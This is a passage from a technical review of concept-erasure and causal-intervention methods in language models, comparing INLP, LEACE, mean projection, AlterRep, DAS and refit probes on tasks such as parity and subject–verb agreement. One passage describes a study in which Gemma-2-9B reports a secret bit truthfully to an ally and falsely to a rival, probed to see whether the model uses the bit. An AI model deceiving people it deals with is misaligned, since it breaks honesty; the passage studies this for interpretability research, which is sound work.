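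### A nonlinear head

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues disregard nonlinear information because, they argue, the final classification layer is linear and can't use it. But in the standard code from Hugging Face, whose library supplied the pretrained models, RoBERTa's classification head passes the classification vector through a dense layer and a tanh function before the linear output layer. According to a forum discussion, *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, this copies BERT's design. Unless the edit came after the tanh step, which the paper's description doesn't suggest, the head processes the edited vector nonlinearly and could use nonlinear information.

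Such a head can easily recover the label using natural logic. Let m be 1 in upward contexts and −1 in downward ones, and let r be 1 if the first word is more specific and −1 if it is more general. For related words, the label is "entailment" exactly when m = r. If all four combinations are equally common, m and r each average zero under both labels, so no linear probe can learn the label from them. But the head can compute tanh(m + r − 1) − tanh(m + r + 1), which is −0.23 when m = r and −1.52 otherwise. An edit that removes only the linear trace of the label would leave m and r for the head to combine. This can't explain the composite result, though, because removing the composite should also remove m and r.

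Even a linear output layer can recover an erased concept if it chooses among more than two labels. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, arranged so that no linear probe can recover a two-valued concept. A four-way linear classifier can still identify a point's quadrant, which reveals the concept. They prove that a two-way classifier cannot leak the concept this way, assuming that probes give only two levels of confidence. MNLI has three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), so the proof does not cover a head trained on it.

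### Incomplete erasure

There are also signs that INLP left linear information behind. The last entailment probe on roberta-large-mnli-help scored 40.56%, almost the same as always answering "entailment" (40.5%) and well below always answering "non-entailment" (59.5%). Some of the probes on BERT also scored below the best constant guess. Such a low score is poor evidence that no linear information remains. In the double-finetuned model, where the edit did lower accuracy, the last probe scored 57.86%, close to the score for always answering "non-entailment".

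In the double-finetuned model, removing the entailment label lowered performance by 16.53 points, but removing the composite lowered it by only 1.67. Completely removing the composite would also have removed the label, so the composite edit was probably incomplete. Its last probe scored 8.08%, far below the 20.6% that a constant guess would get. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the run on the entailment label may have removed other directions that the head needed.

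The small amount of data may have contributed. The training part of NLI-XY has only 2,894 pairs, built from a smaller set of templates that never appear in the test set. If Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues fitted INLP to that part, some of the directions INLP found may represent particular templates instead of the answer, which the head learned to detect by training on far more text.

The published results don't show whether roberta-large-mnli-help kept its accuracy because of a nonlinear head, incomplete erasure, or both. LEACE could help distinguish these explanations, since it needs no trained probe. If the class means stayed equal on the test set after LEACE and the head still scored 78%, incomplete erasure would be a much weaker explanation. Training a new classifier with the same architecture as the head on the edited vectors would show how much label information such a head could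 recover.

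## Refitting the probe after removal in small sequence models

In the inference experiments, the last probes were too erratic to show whether INLP had removed the answer. Jiang's single-author preprint *Refit the Probe* (June 2026) focuses on that question in small models trained on three artificial tasks. After each edit, Jiang trains a new probe on the edited hidden states and compares its accuracy with the original probe's. Jiang finds that removing one probe direction almost never removes the property.

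### Tasks whose answers the model must hold

Each model reads a sequence and gives an answer at every position.

- In parity, the sequence consists of 0s and 1s, and the answer is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- In permutation composition, each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three. The answer is the resulting arrangement, one of six, and the order of the tokens matters.
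- In bracket depth, the answer is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10. This equals openings minus closings, so a model can find it by counting, without tracking which type of bracket is open.

Jiang trained five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Mamba replaces attention with a running state that each token updates. All five architectures have four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers, and the largest have about 830,000 parameters. Jiang trained each architecture on each task with four random seeds, for a total of 60 runs, and also fine-tuned three pretrained models, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Mamba-130M.

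The probe's target in these tasks is the model's correct output. A model that solves parity computes its answer from its last hidden state, so that state must contain the parity in some form. Complete removal at the last layer would therefore ruin the model's performance, and an edit there that leaves performance intact has not completely removed the concept. In nearly every small model, parity and permutations become fully readable only at the last layer.

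### What a new probe recovers

After Jiang projected out one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 runs. The two exceptions were both Mamba runs on parity, and accuracy dropped substantially in one of them. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on bracket depth and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in Jiang's example of Mamba on parity. New probes still recovered the accuracy when Jiang removed every independent direction in the original probe's weights, which is five directions for the six permutations.

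Jiang concludes that neither a large nor a small drop in task accuracy shows whether the model needs the property, because the property is still available after the edit. A small drop is then unsurprising. A large drop shows that the model is fragile to the loss of one direction, which is a weaker claim than that it cannot work without the property. (Other edits do change behaviour, but through pathways the model normally leaves inactive.)

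Removing one probe direction reduced the transformer's accuracy on bracket depth by nearly a third, even though a probe refitted afterwards still recovered depth perfectly. Jiang also removed random directions along which the hidden states vary about as much as along the probe directions, and this reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%. The model therefore uses some information along the probe direction, even if that direction doesn't contain all the information about depth.

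The refit check gives a similar result in larger models. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, removed ten language directions from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In three of them, the original probe's accuracy at telling eleven languages apart fell from 100% to between 24% and 36%. New probes trained after the removal scored above 99.7% in every test. Removing directions chosen only because the hidden states vary most along them lowered the original probe's accuracy in the same three models to between 19% and 36%. The original probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the removed directions were specific to language.

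This recovery may come from a change of data rather than a hidden copy of the language. One of the two methods Punglia and colleagues used is mean projection, which removes exactly the space spanned by the differences between the eleven class means. That space needs at most ten directions. After its removal, no linear probe could beat a constant guess on the data that supplied the means. But they computed the means on one set of translated mathematics problems and trained the new probes on another, so differences between languages that occur only in the second set would survive. Training new probes on the first set would show how much of the recovery comes from this change.

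### A label stored twice

Jiang illustrates the problem with a label y, equal to 1 or −1, that appears twice in the hidden state: h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first coordinate, projecting out its direction gives (0, y). The original probe then fails, but a new one can recover y from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if it also uses the first coordinate, but doesn't change if it uses the second. The first outcome matches Jiang's result for bracket depth and the second matches the result for parity, though the example doesn't establish how the trained models route the information.

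Jiang's own probe would weight both copies equally here, because its training penalises the sum of the squared weights, and that sum is smaller for weights of ½ and ½ than for 1 and 0. Projecting out the probe's direction would therefore leave (0, 0).

The problem returns when the copies differ in size. Let h = (y, 3y). Jiang divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before training, which makes the copies identical, so the probe gives them equal weight. Converting the probe back to the original coordinates divides its weights by 1 and 3, so the direction is proportional to (3, 1). Projecting it out gives

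h' = (−0.8y, 2.4y).

A new probe trained after the edit still recovers y perfectly. A frozen reader of the second coordinate still predicts y correctly every time, but a frozen reader of the first is now wrong every time because the edit reversed that coordinate's sign. The mean difference points along (1, 3), and projecting out that direction would have removed both copies of y at once.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues described the two-copy problem earlier, for counterfactual interventions, in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022). They changed BERT's hidden states step by step until a nonlinear probe predicted a different sentence structure. If the probe uses only one copy of the structure, this procedure changes only that copy, and the output of a model that uses the other copy doesn't change.

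The dropout probe is designed not to rely on a single copy of the concept. During training, a layer in front of the probe sets a random selection of its inputs to zero, and the selection changes with every batch, so any one copy is sometimes missing.

To test whether BERT holds redundant copies, Tucker and colleagues split each hidden state from its fourth layer in half and estimated how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the sentence's syntactic tree. The halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), but the whole vector carried only 2.7, so the halves must largely repeat each other. These estimates are lower bounds, so the exact overlap is uncertain.

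In an ambiguous sentence such as "The man saw the girl and the dog … tall", the missing verb can be "was" or "were", depending on the structure. When BERT was tested on such sentences, edits guided by ordinary probes for tree depth had little or no effect on its choice of verb, while edits guided by dropout probes for the same property had a much larger effect. Edits guided by dropout probes also had clear effects in a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering, where a 2021 study had found none. Dropout probes predicted syntax less accurately than ordinary probes, so greater accuracy does not explain their larger effects.

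The same method found no effect in two BERT models fine-tuned for natural language inference. Those models answered "entailment" to every test item, before and after the edits, and no edit changed a probability by more than one percentage point. A test on which a model always gives the same answer is unlikely to show that the model uses syntax.

### Removing many directions

To remove more of the property, Jiang ran INLP one direction at a time until a new probe's accuracy fell to chance or the total reached 100 directions. Jiang then removed all these directions from the running model and ran the random-direction control. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost, with the standard deviation across four seeds. A loss of 100% means the model's accuracy fell to chance.

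| Task | Model | Directions removed (average) | New probe accuracy (%) | Loss after INLP (%) | Loss after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (chance 50%) | Transformer | 96 | 65.6 | 94.5 ± 5.3 | 0.1 |
| | Mamba | 72 | 51.2 | 46.4 ± 39.6 | 0.0 |
| | Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7 | 97.2 ± 3.3 | 0.0 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 85.9 | 96.5 ± 4.5 | 0.0 |
| | GRU | 100 | 64.6 | 77.9 ± 40.4 | 2.4 |
| Permutations (chance 16.7%) | Transformer | 96 | 19.4 | 96.8 ± 1.0 | 3.9 |
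| | Mamba | 97 | 22.2 | 97.4 ± 3.0 | 1.0 |
| | Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4 | 98.1 ± 1.1 | 2.1 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 56.1 | 92.5 ± 7.8 | 0.0 |
| | GRU | 100 | 34.9 | 85.3 ± 9.3 | 2.8 |

Removing one direction reduced these models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. INLP reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. Since the models must use the answer they output, the small drops after removing one direction were false negatives.

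The actual contrast may be less sharp than in these figures. An appendix gives single-direction losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. Both exceed the 4.9% maximum, and Jiang doesn't explain the discrepancy. The transformer's 94.5% loss under INLP is still far above 32%. Mamba's average loss rises only from 19% to 46%, and both of its figures vary widely between seeds.

In seven of the ten combinations, at least one run reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. In the most extreme case, the LSTM on parity, a new probe still identified the parity 85.9% of the time, yet the model lost almost all of its above-chance accuracy. That drop shows that the frozen output layer could no longer use the parity information that remained. By Jiang's own argument, it can't show that the model needs parity, because parity was still available.

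The random-direction control is also easy to pass on parity. Removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional state leaves, on average, 22% of the squared length of the mean difference. The remaining part still points towards the correct class, which can be enough to choose between two answers. Random removal does more harm on bracket depth, where the model must distinguish 11 answers. Removing 100 random directions reduces performance on that task by 31% to 64%, so Jiang compares the methods at 32 directions instead. With 32 directions removed, INLP reduces performance by 83% in the transformer and by 56% and 67% in the two Mamba models, compared with less than 4% for random removal. Random removal does more harm to the LSTM (28%, compared with 57% for INLP) and the GRU (14%, compared with 73%).

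Jiang treats the number of directions INLP removes as a sign of redundancy, but that number also depends on how well each probe direction matches the mean difference. Mean projection or LEACE would need to remove only one direction for parity, five for permutations and ten for bracket depth, however many copies of the answer the hidden state holds. Using either method here would avoid removing most of the hidden state, and would test whether the large drops under INLP come from losing the answer itself.

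### When the new probe fails

In one Mamba run on parity, after INLP removed 23 directions, a refitted probe's accuracy was 51.4%, close to chance, but the model still solved the task. Jiang reports this as the only run in which a completed erasure did not hurt the model's performance.

The model must have used parity, because parity was its output, and no later block could have recovered it from elsewhere, because this was the last layer. The edited state must therefore still have contained parity in a form that the probe missed. The encoding may have been nonlinear, since a normalisation step comes between the last layer and the output, or the probe's training may have failed to find a weak linear signal. Jiang found that a small neural network beat the linear probe by at most 0.75 points on unedited states at the layers that mattered most. Training the same network on the edited states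 from this run would help distinguish the two explanations.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a similar problem in a game where a language model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Removing one direction from Gemma-2-9B left its behaviour unchanged, and a new probe still recovered the bit perfectly. Jayabahu therefore drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the bit.

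INLP gave a less orderly result. Jayabahu scored new probes by how reliably they ranked examples with one value of the bit above examples with the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At layer 24, new probes scored 0.913 with four directions removed and 0.997 with eight removed. Removing more directions can't add information, so if the eight included the first four, as they normally do in INLP, a probe scoring 0.997 also existed after four, but training did not find it. Recovering the property with a new probe proves that it remains, but failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that it is gone.

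Correlated labels can also mislead the refit check, because the new probe may learn a different property from the original one. In another experiment, Jayabahu trained probes for the bit only on trials with an ally, where the true bit always matches the required answer. For one version of the prompt, a newly trained probe and an older probe trained under another prompt both classified new ally trials perfectly. On trials with a rival, the new probe scored 0.080 and the older one 0.986, so the new probe had evidently learned to track the required answer.

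### Incomplete erasure in pretrained models

For the pretrained models, Jiang raised the limit to 256 directions, a third of their 768 dimensions. Even so, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance.

| Task | Model | Probe before (%) | New probe after INLP (%) | Loss after INLP (%) | Loss after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 98.1 | 53.8 | 71.3 ± 35.2 | 2.4 |
| | Mamba-130M | 98.0 | 63.5 | 88.6 ± 19.1 | 1.3 |
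| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 98.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 ± 10.0 | 41.8 |
| | Mamba-130M | 98.7 | 49.2 | 71.3 ± 14.9 | 10.3 |

Jiang treats these losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. That holds only if INLP removes nothing else the model uses. In the first two-coordinate example, the output of a reader that did not use the class changed after an incomplete edit but not after a complete one.

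Results vary enough between seeds to change the conclusion about a single model. The GRU's average loss of 77.9% on parity, with a standard deviation of 40.4, would fit three seeds that lost nearly everything and one that lost about a sixth. Jiang therefore relies on the pattern across models and tasks, and does not attribute the small Mamba's weak result to its architecture.

### Three measurement errors

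Jiang identifies three errors that can make a single-direction result meaningless even before the refit check. One comes from standardising the features. Dividing the probe's weights by each coordinate's standard deviation can produce a direction along which the hidden states barely vary, so projecting it out hardly changes them. In pretrained Mamba on parity, the hidden states varied no more along the probe direction than along an average random one. The model lost 0.02% of its above-chance accuracy when that direction was removed, but this doesn't show whether it uses parity. Jiang disregards a single-direction result unless the hidden states vary at least three times as much along the probe direction as along a random one.

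Choosing the layer with the best probe accuracy causes another error when layers tie. On bracket depth, every small architecture has two to four consecutive layers at which the probe is perfect, so the chosen layer can change with the seed. For the small Mamba, this rule picked layer 2 in two runs and layer 3 in the other two (Jiang numbers layers from 0). Removing one direction worsened performance by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3. Averaging the four runs would make this difference between layers look like a difference between trained models. Jiang instead uses the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best accuracy.

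The third error is to train the probe on one tensor and edit another. The software for Mamba returns each block's output separately from the running sum of the earlier blocks, and the full hidden state is the two added together. Using the running sum alone gives the state from one block too early, which is off by 31% of the true state's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. The mismatch can also occur in Pythia, because its software returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation, while an edit to the last block acts before it.

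Jiang had made this mistake in an earlier analysis, editing a tensor on which the probe had not been trained. The results suggested that no layer of pretrained Mamba was fragile. After the correction, removing one direction at layer 19 reduced Mamba's above-chance accuracy on bracket depth by 46%.

### The most readable layer is not the most fragile

Jiang removed one probe direction at each layer of the pretrained models, editing the same tensor the probe was fitted to. For bracket depth, the removal did the most damage at an earlier layer than the one where the probe was most accurate.

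| Model | Layer with best probe | Probe accuracy (%) | Loss at that layer (%) | Layer with greatest loss | Greatest loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 98.8 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 98.8 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

The distance between the two peaks depends partly on the rule for breaking ties. Pythia-160M's probe is at or near its best from layer 6 onwards, and Jiang's tie rule selects a layer between 6 and 10, depending on the run. That range includes the most fragile layer, 7. For Mamba, the rule selects layers 20 to 23, just after the most fragile one. The stronger evidence comes from Mamba's final layers, where the probe is most accurate and removing its direction does almost no damage.

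The separation appears only on bracket depth. On parity and permutations, both of Pythia-160M's peaks are at the last layer, where the losses are small. At every layer of Mamba, on both of these tasks, removing the probe direction does less than three times as much damage as removing a random one.

Mamba's late layers nevertheless contain the information it needs to answer. At layer 22, Jiang replaced the whole hidden state at one position with the state from an input that had a different answer. This closed 97.5% of the gap between the two inputs' output scores on parity and 98.4% on bracket depth, although only one more block followed and it still received the original states at every other position.

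## Comparing methods on subject–verb agreement

When Jiang replaced a whole hidden state with the state from another input, this gave the model a different answer rather than removing the answer. An edit along a few directions can also change a property's value. Grammatical number is a good property for comparing such edits with removal because the correct behaviour is clear. After "The boy with the keys", the verb should be "locks". If an edit makes the model treat the subject as plural, it should prefer "lock".

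### Scoring edits with separate probes

Canby and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, masked the verb, and edited BERT's hidden state for the masked token, targeting the subject's grammatical number. They also tracked the number of a noun that comes just before the verb but is not its subject, which the edit should leave unchanged. Without an edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.62% of the test sentences.

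One set of probes guided the edits, and a separate set of validation probes scored them. The validation probes were small neural networks trained on different sentences. At the last layer, they identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

Let p be the probability of "singular" that a validation probe gives after the edit. If the edit should make the subject plural, its completeness is 1 − p. If the edit should remove number, the target is an even split between singular and plural, and completeness is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is 1 when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other noun, as a share of the largest possible change. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability, which is low whenever either score is low.

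### From removing number to flipping it

Two of the six edits, INLP and RLACE, remove grammatical number. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues introduced RLACE in 2022. It trains a linear classifier to predict number from the projected states while training the projection to raise the classifier's loss. The experimenter chooses in advance how many dimensions the projection removes.

AlterRep, which Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2021, reuses INLP's directions to flip number. It first removes every component that INLP would remove, then adds each one back with the sign of the desired number:

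h' = Ph + αs(|h·w₁|w₁ + … + |h·w_k|w_k).

Here P is INLP's projection, each w is a probe direction that gives plural subjects positive scores, s is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose there is one direction and a singular subject has a component of −2 along it. INLP changes this component to 0. AlterRep with α = 1 changes it to 2, which makes the edited state a mirror image of the original.

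The other three edits use a nonlinear probe. They change the hidden state to lower the probe's loss for the opposite grammatical number, without changing any coordinate by more than a fixed amount. FGSM does this in one step, PGD takes 40 smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several search methods. All three come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier makes a mistake.

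The table gives the last-layer scores, with each edit at its most reliable strength.

| Edit | Effect on number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Flips, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Flips, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Flips, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Flips, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
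| RLACE | Removes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The selectivity scores cover only one other property, and only about one sentence in six contains the noun that carries that property. The scores would not detect damage to word meaning, for example.

The gradient-based edits are the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep is the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE are the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in its early and middle layers and more linearly near the output.

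For the early layers, this evidence comes only from validation probes, because Canby and colleagues measured BERT's choice of verb only after editing the last layer. Adversarial changes designed for one network often cause errors in another network trained on the same task. A gradient-based edit could therefore cause errors in a nonlinear validation probe without changing what BERT's later layers compute.

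At the last layer, AlterRep lowered BERT's accuracy almost to zero at most strengths. The gradient-based edits could lower it as much, but only at strengths that also reduced their selectivity. Canby and colleagues take the larger effect of the more reliable edits as support for their measure. However, a perfect flip should make BERT choose the wrong verb every time, whereas a perfect removal should only stop its choice from depending on the subject. If BERT then always chose the singular, it would still be right in about 70% of the test sentences. Accuracy should therefore drop more after flipping even if both edits work perfectly.

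### Is an even split a fair target for removal?

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers but score 1.00 and 0.33 on completeness. (The paper's discussion gives 0.35 for INLP, but 0.33 matches its reliability score.) Canby and colleagues argue that the problem lies with removal itself. A flipped state corresponds to a real sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy", but no English noun has its number "nullified". The validation probes were not trained on states without number, so they may handle them badly. Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may not be an effective approach to causal probing.

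Some English nouns, such as "sheep", leave number undecided until the verb. The experiment did not use hidden states after "The sheep", which would give at least a rough idea of what a state with undecided number looks like.

A larger difficulty is that a validation probe can give singular and plural unequal probabilities even when the edited states contain no information about number. For example, if an edit projects out a linear validation probe's own direction, the probe's output depends only on its constant b. With b = 2, the probe assigns 88% probability to one number and 12% to the other for every token. Completeness would then be 0.24, although the prediction no longer depends on the subject. A nonlinear validation probe can have a similar bias on edited states.

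Unequal class sizes make such a bias likely. Canby and colleagues kept the natural proportions when they trained the validation probes, and 69.8% of the test sentences have singular subjects. If a probe fell back on this proportion after a perfect removal, the score would be only 0.60. They defend the even split by arguing that a frozen probe can't relearn the proportions from edited states. But the probe has already learned them from unedited states, and its training doesn't teach it to predict 50% when the evidence is gone.

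Removal also has a much narrower target than a flip. To score 0.99, a removal must bring the probe's log-odds within 0.02 of zero, whereas a flip only has to push them past 4.6 in the right direction, and overshooting doesn't lower the score.

Class proportions alone don't explain INLP's score, since 0.33 is well below 0.60. Some information about grammatical number may have survived in nonlinear form. Both removal methods had higher completeness under linear validation probes, though the ranking of the methods barely changed. But an average of 0.33 could also come from a probe that assigns 83.5% probability to the same grammatical number for every sentence. Either a refit check or a report of how often the validation probes still identify the original number would distinguish these explanations.

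The comparison with AlterRep doesn't settle the question either. AlterRep worked best at a strength of α = 0.1. If the directions had length one, its result would differ from INLP's by only a tenth of the removed components, yet the probe would predict the opposite number with certainty. The published formula doesn't scale the weight vectors to length one, so the real change may have been larger. In either case, AlterRep's success shows that INLP's directions control the validation probe's prediction. INLP's low completeness is therefore poor evidence that its directions are wrong.

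An even split is a reasonable target for testing whether edited states look neutral to a classifier trained on unedited ones, but a poor test of whether they still contain the subject's number. Canby and colleagues' conclusion also covers only two removal methods. RLACE was most reliable when it removed 33 dimensions. They did not test mean projection or LEACE, which would need to remove only one.

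### Swapping one component between paired sentences

Edits that need no neutral value avoid this problem. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared ways of finding a direction by copying one component of a hidden state from one sentence to another. Their benchmark has 29 tasks, each based on pairs of sentences that require different next words. Three concern subject–verb agreement. In one of these, a pair might begin:

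- The author near the senators (is)
- The authors near the senators (are)

The model runs on the first sentence, the base, and receives one component from the second, the source. With a direction a of length one, the edit is

h' = h_base + [(h_source − h_base)·a]a.

The edited state takes its component along a from the source and everything else from the base. If a carries the model's information about number, the model should now assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

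The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap changes the odds of the source's word against the base's word. For example, if "is" is eight times as likely as "are" before the swap and "are" is eight times as likely as "is" after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 64 and the score is 4.16. A score of 0 means the swap has no effect. Arora and colleagues take the best score in each layer and average these over all layers.

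The comparison covers seven ways of choosing the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the only one that trains on the model's output. It freezes the model, performs the swap, and adjusts the direction a by gradient descent to make the source sentence's word more likely. The probe, the mean difference and LDA use only hidden states and labels. PCA takes the direction in which the hidden states vary most, and k-means takes the difference between two clusters found without labels. A random direction is the baseline.

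Because DAS trains on the model's output, it might be able to make the model produce almost anything. To test this, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct words with "dog" and "give", repeated the experiment, and subtracted the new score from the original. The table gives results for Pythia-1b. The agreement columns show averages of the published scores for the three subject–verb tasks, and the last row shows the results of copying the whole hidden state.

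| Source of the direction | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted | Agreement | Agreement, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 5.91 | 4.27 |
| Probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 4.92 | 6.59 |
| Mean difference | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.94 | 5.23 |
| k-means | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| PCA | 2.07 | 1.78 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Whole state | 4.23 | 4.29 | 4.95 | 6.53 |

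DAS has by far the highest score before the adjustment, but the probe overtakes it afterwards. The same reversal occurs in every Pythia model from 160 million parameters upwards. Arora and colleagues conclude that access to the output accounts for much of DAS's advantage. They also found that DAS produced an effect in a newly initialised model, which had not yet learned any grammar.

The adjustment is itself affected by agreement, since "give" is a plural verb form and changing the subject's number should change its odds against "dog". The probe, the mean difference and the whole-state swap all score higher on agreement after the adjustment, which can happen only if the swap moved the odds of the two arbitrary words in the wrong direction. The grammar of "give" may explain this, so the size of the probe's lead on these tasks deserves some caution.

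PCA and k-means do badly on agreement because neither uses labels for grammatical number. Which nouns appear probably causes more of the variation between these sentences than whether the nouns are singular or plural.

### An error in the published scores

The gap between the probe and the mean difference may come mostly from a programming error. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that CausalGym's released code swaps the token positions of the base and the source. As a result, the code reads or copies the wrong token unless both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the edited position. The error affects 19 of the 29 tasks, including all three on subject–verb agreement.

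Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and repeated those 19 tasks on the five models with up to 410 million parameters. The mean difference method's score rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and the probes reached 96–100%. DAS still scored higher than every other method. They did not rerun Pythia-1b, so its scores above still contain the error.

The ten unaffected tasks suggest what a corrected Pythia-1b row would look like. On these tasks the probe averages 4.28, the mean difference 4.26, the whole-state swap 4.28 and DAS 10.31. Intervening on the probe or mean-difference direction alone therefore has about the same average effect as swapping the entire hidden state.

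### Why LDA fails

LDA averages only 0.16 on the unaffected tasks, so the error can't explain its failure. Arora and colleagues don't explain it either. The most likely reason, which their experiments don't test, is that LDA finds a direction that separates the classes well but along which paired sentences hardly differ.

Let c be grammatical number, coded as 1 or −1, and let the hidden state be h = (c + n, 0.1n), where n is noise unrelated to number. The score x − 10y cancels the noise and equals c exactly, so LDA would choose the direction (1, −10) and classify every sentence correctly. Now take a singular and a plural sentence with the same noise. Their hidden states differ by (2, 0), but a swap along the LDA direction changes the base sentence's hidden state by only about (0.02, −0.20). If the model uses the first coordinate to determine number, the swap moves that coordinate only 1%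 of the way to its value in the other sentence. A swap along the mean difference, which points along (1, 0), moves it all the way.

The same thing can happen in many directions with real data. Arora and colleagues fitted each direction on 400 examples, but Pythia-1b's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions. With so few examples, some directions show almost no variation within a class by chance, and LDA gives them large weights.

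Results for penalised probes fit this explanation. A heavy penalty on a logistic probe's weights pulls its direction towards the mean difference. In Pythia-70m, the probe's score rose from 1.72 without a penalty to 2.70 with a strong one. Arora and colleagues leave the reason for this rise open.

### A swap is not an erasure

A high score means that swapping one value for another along a direction can change the verb. None of these scores measures how well removing the direction would erase number, because erasure requires that nothing else in the state reveal the number.

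The two can differ when the state stores number twice, as in Jiang's two-copy example. If the model uses only one copy, swapping that copy changes the verb every time, but projecting it out leaves the other copy intact. DAS training rewards only a change in the output, so it does not favour including the unused copy.

CausalGym also needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, so Arora and colleagues worked with templates. Canby and colleagues could use ordinary text from Wikipedia because INLP and AlterRep need only labelled sentences.

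### Directions that work through an inactive pathway

DAS scores 10.74, while swapping the whole state scores 4.23. This is puzzling because copying one component should not reveal more about the model's use of grammatical number than copying the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, for small changes, the effects of swapping each orthogonal component of a state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. One component's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction. Training DAS to maximise the effect favours such a component. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole-state swap, most of the excess disappeared.

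On agreement, DAS scores 5.91, only about a fifth more than the whole-state swap. Its high average comes in large part from other tasks. For example, it scores 22.09, against 3.20 for the whole-state swap, on sentences like "While the students dressed the comedian who told bad jokes", where a missing comma changes the expected continuation.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described how a trained direction can mislead by combining two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation. One, called disconnected, differs between the two sentences but doesn't affect the output. The other, called dormant, can affect the output but has the same value in both sentences.

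In a two-coordinate example, the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant, with a base state of (−1, 0) and a source state of (1, 0). Copying the whole source state gives (1, 0), and the output doesn't change because the second coordinate is still 0. Swapping only the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1). The difference between the states in the first coordinate has now changed the second, so the output changes as though the model had been using the first coordinate.

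Makelov and colleagues think this is a particular danger in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which expand the hidden state into a longer vector and then compress it, discarding many directions entirely. Any discarded direction along which the sentences differ can serve as the disconnected half. They found an example in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, swapping along the misleading direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%.

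Makelov and colleagues consider hidden states, which CausalGym edits, less prone to the problem. They also used DAS to find a hidden-state direction for the same task and confirmed with further experiments that the model uses it. Even that direction had a larger effect than the whole-state swap (140.7% against 123.6%), so a larger effect does not by itself prove that a direction is misleading. A direction can also be misleading without a larger effect, as in their toy network, where a misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

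They note that the same mathematics could also describe a layer with two components that both carry the property but normally cancel, so that swapping one of them reveals a real mechanism. They find this implausible because such pairs seem likely to exist in every feed-forward layer between two parts of the model that pass the property along.

Wu and colleagues disputed the charge of illusion in a 2024 reply. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu and colleagues argue that these effects can still be meaningful, and that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

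The dispute is partly about which question an experiment should answer. A dormant pathway is a real part of the network, and is worth studying to learn how the model could be made to behave. But amnesic probing is meant to identify what the model uses on ordinary sentences, so an effect through a pathway that is inactive on those sentences counts as a false positive.

### Where BERT uses number

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) removed grammatical number from BERT's hidden states and measured the effect on agreement to find where the model uses number. They found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, that it encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, and that information about number passes from the noun to its verb in particular layers.

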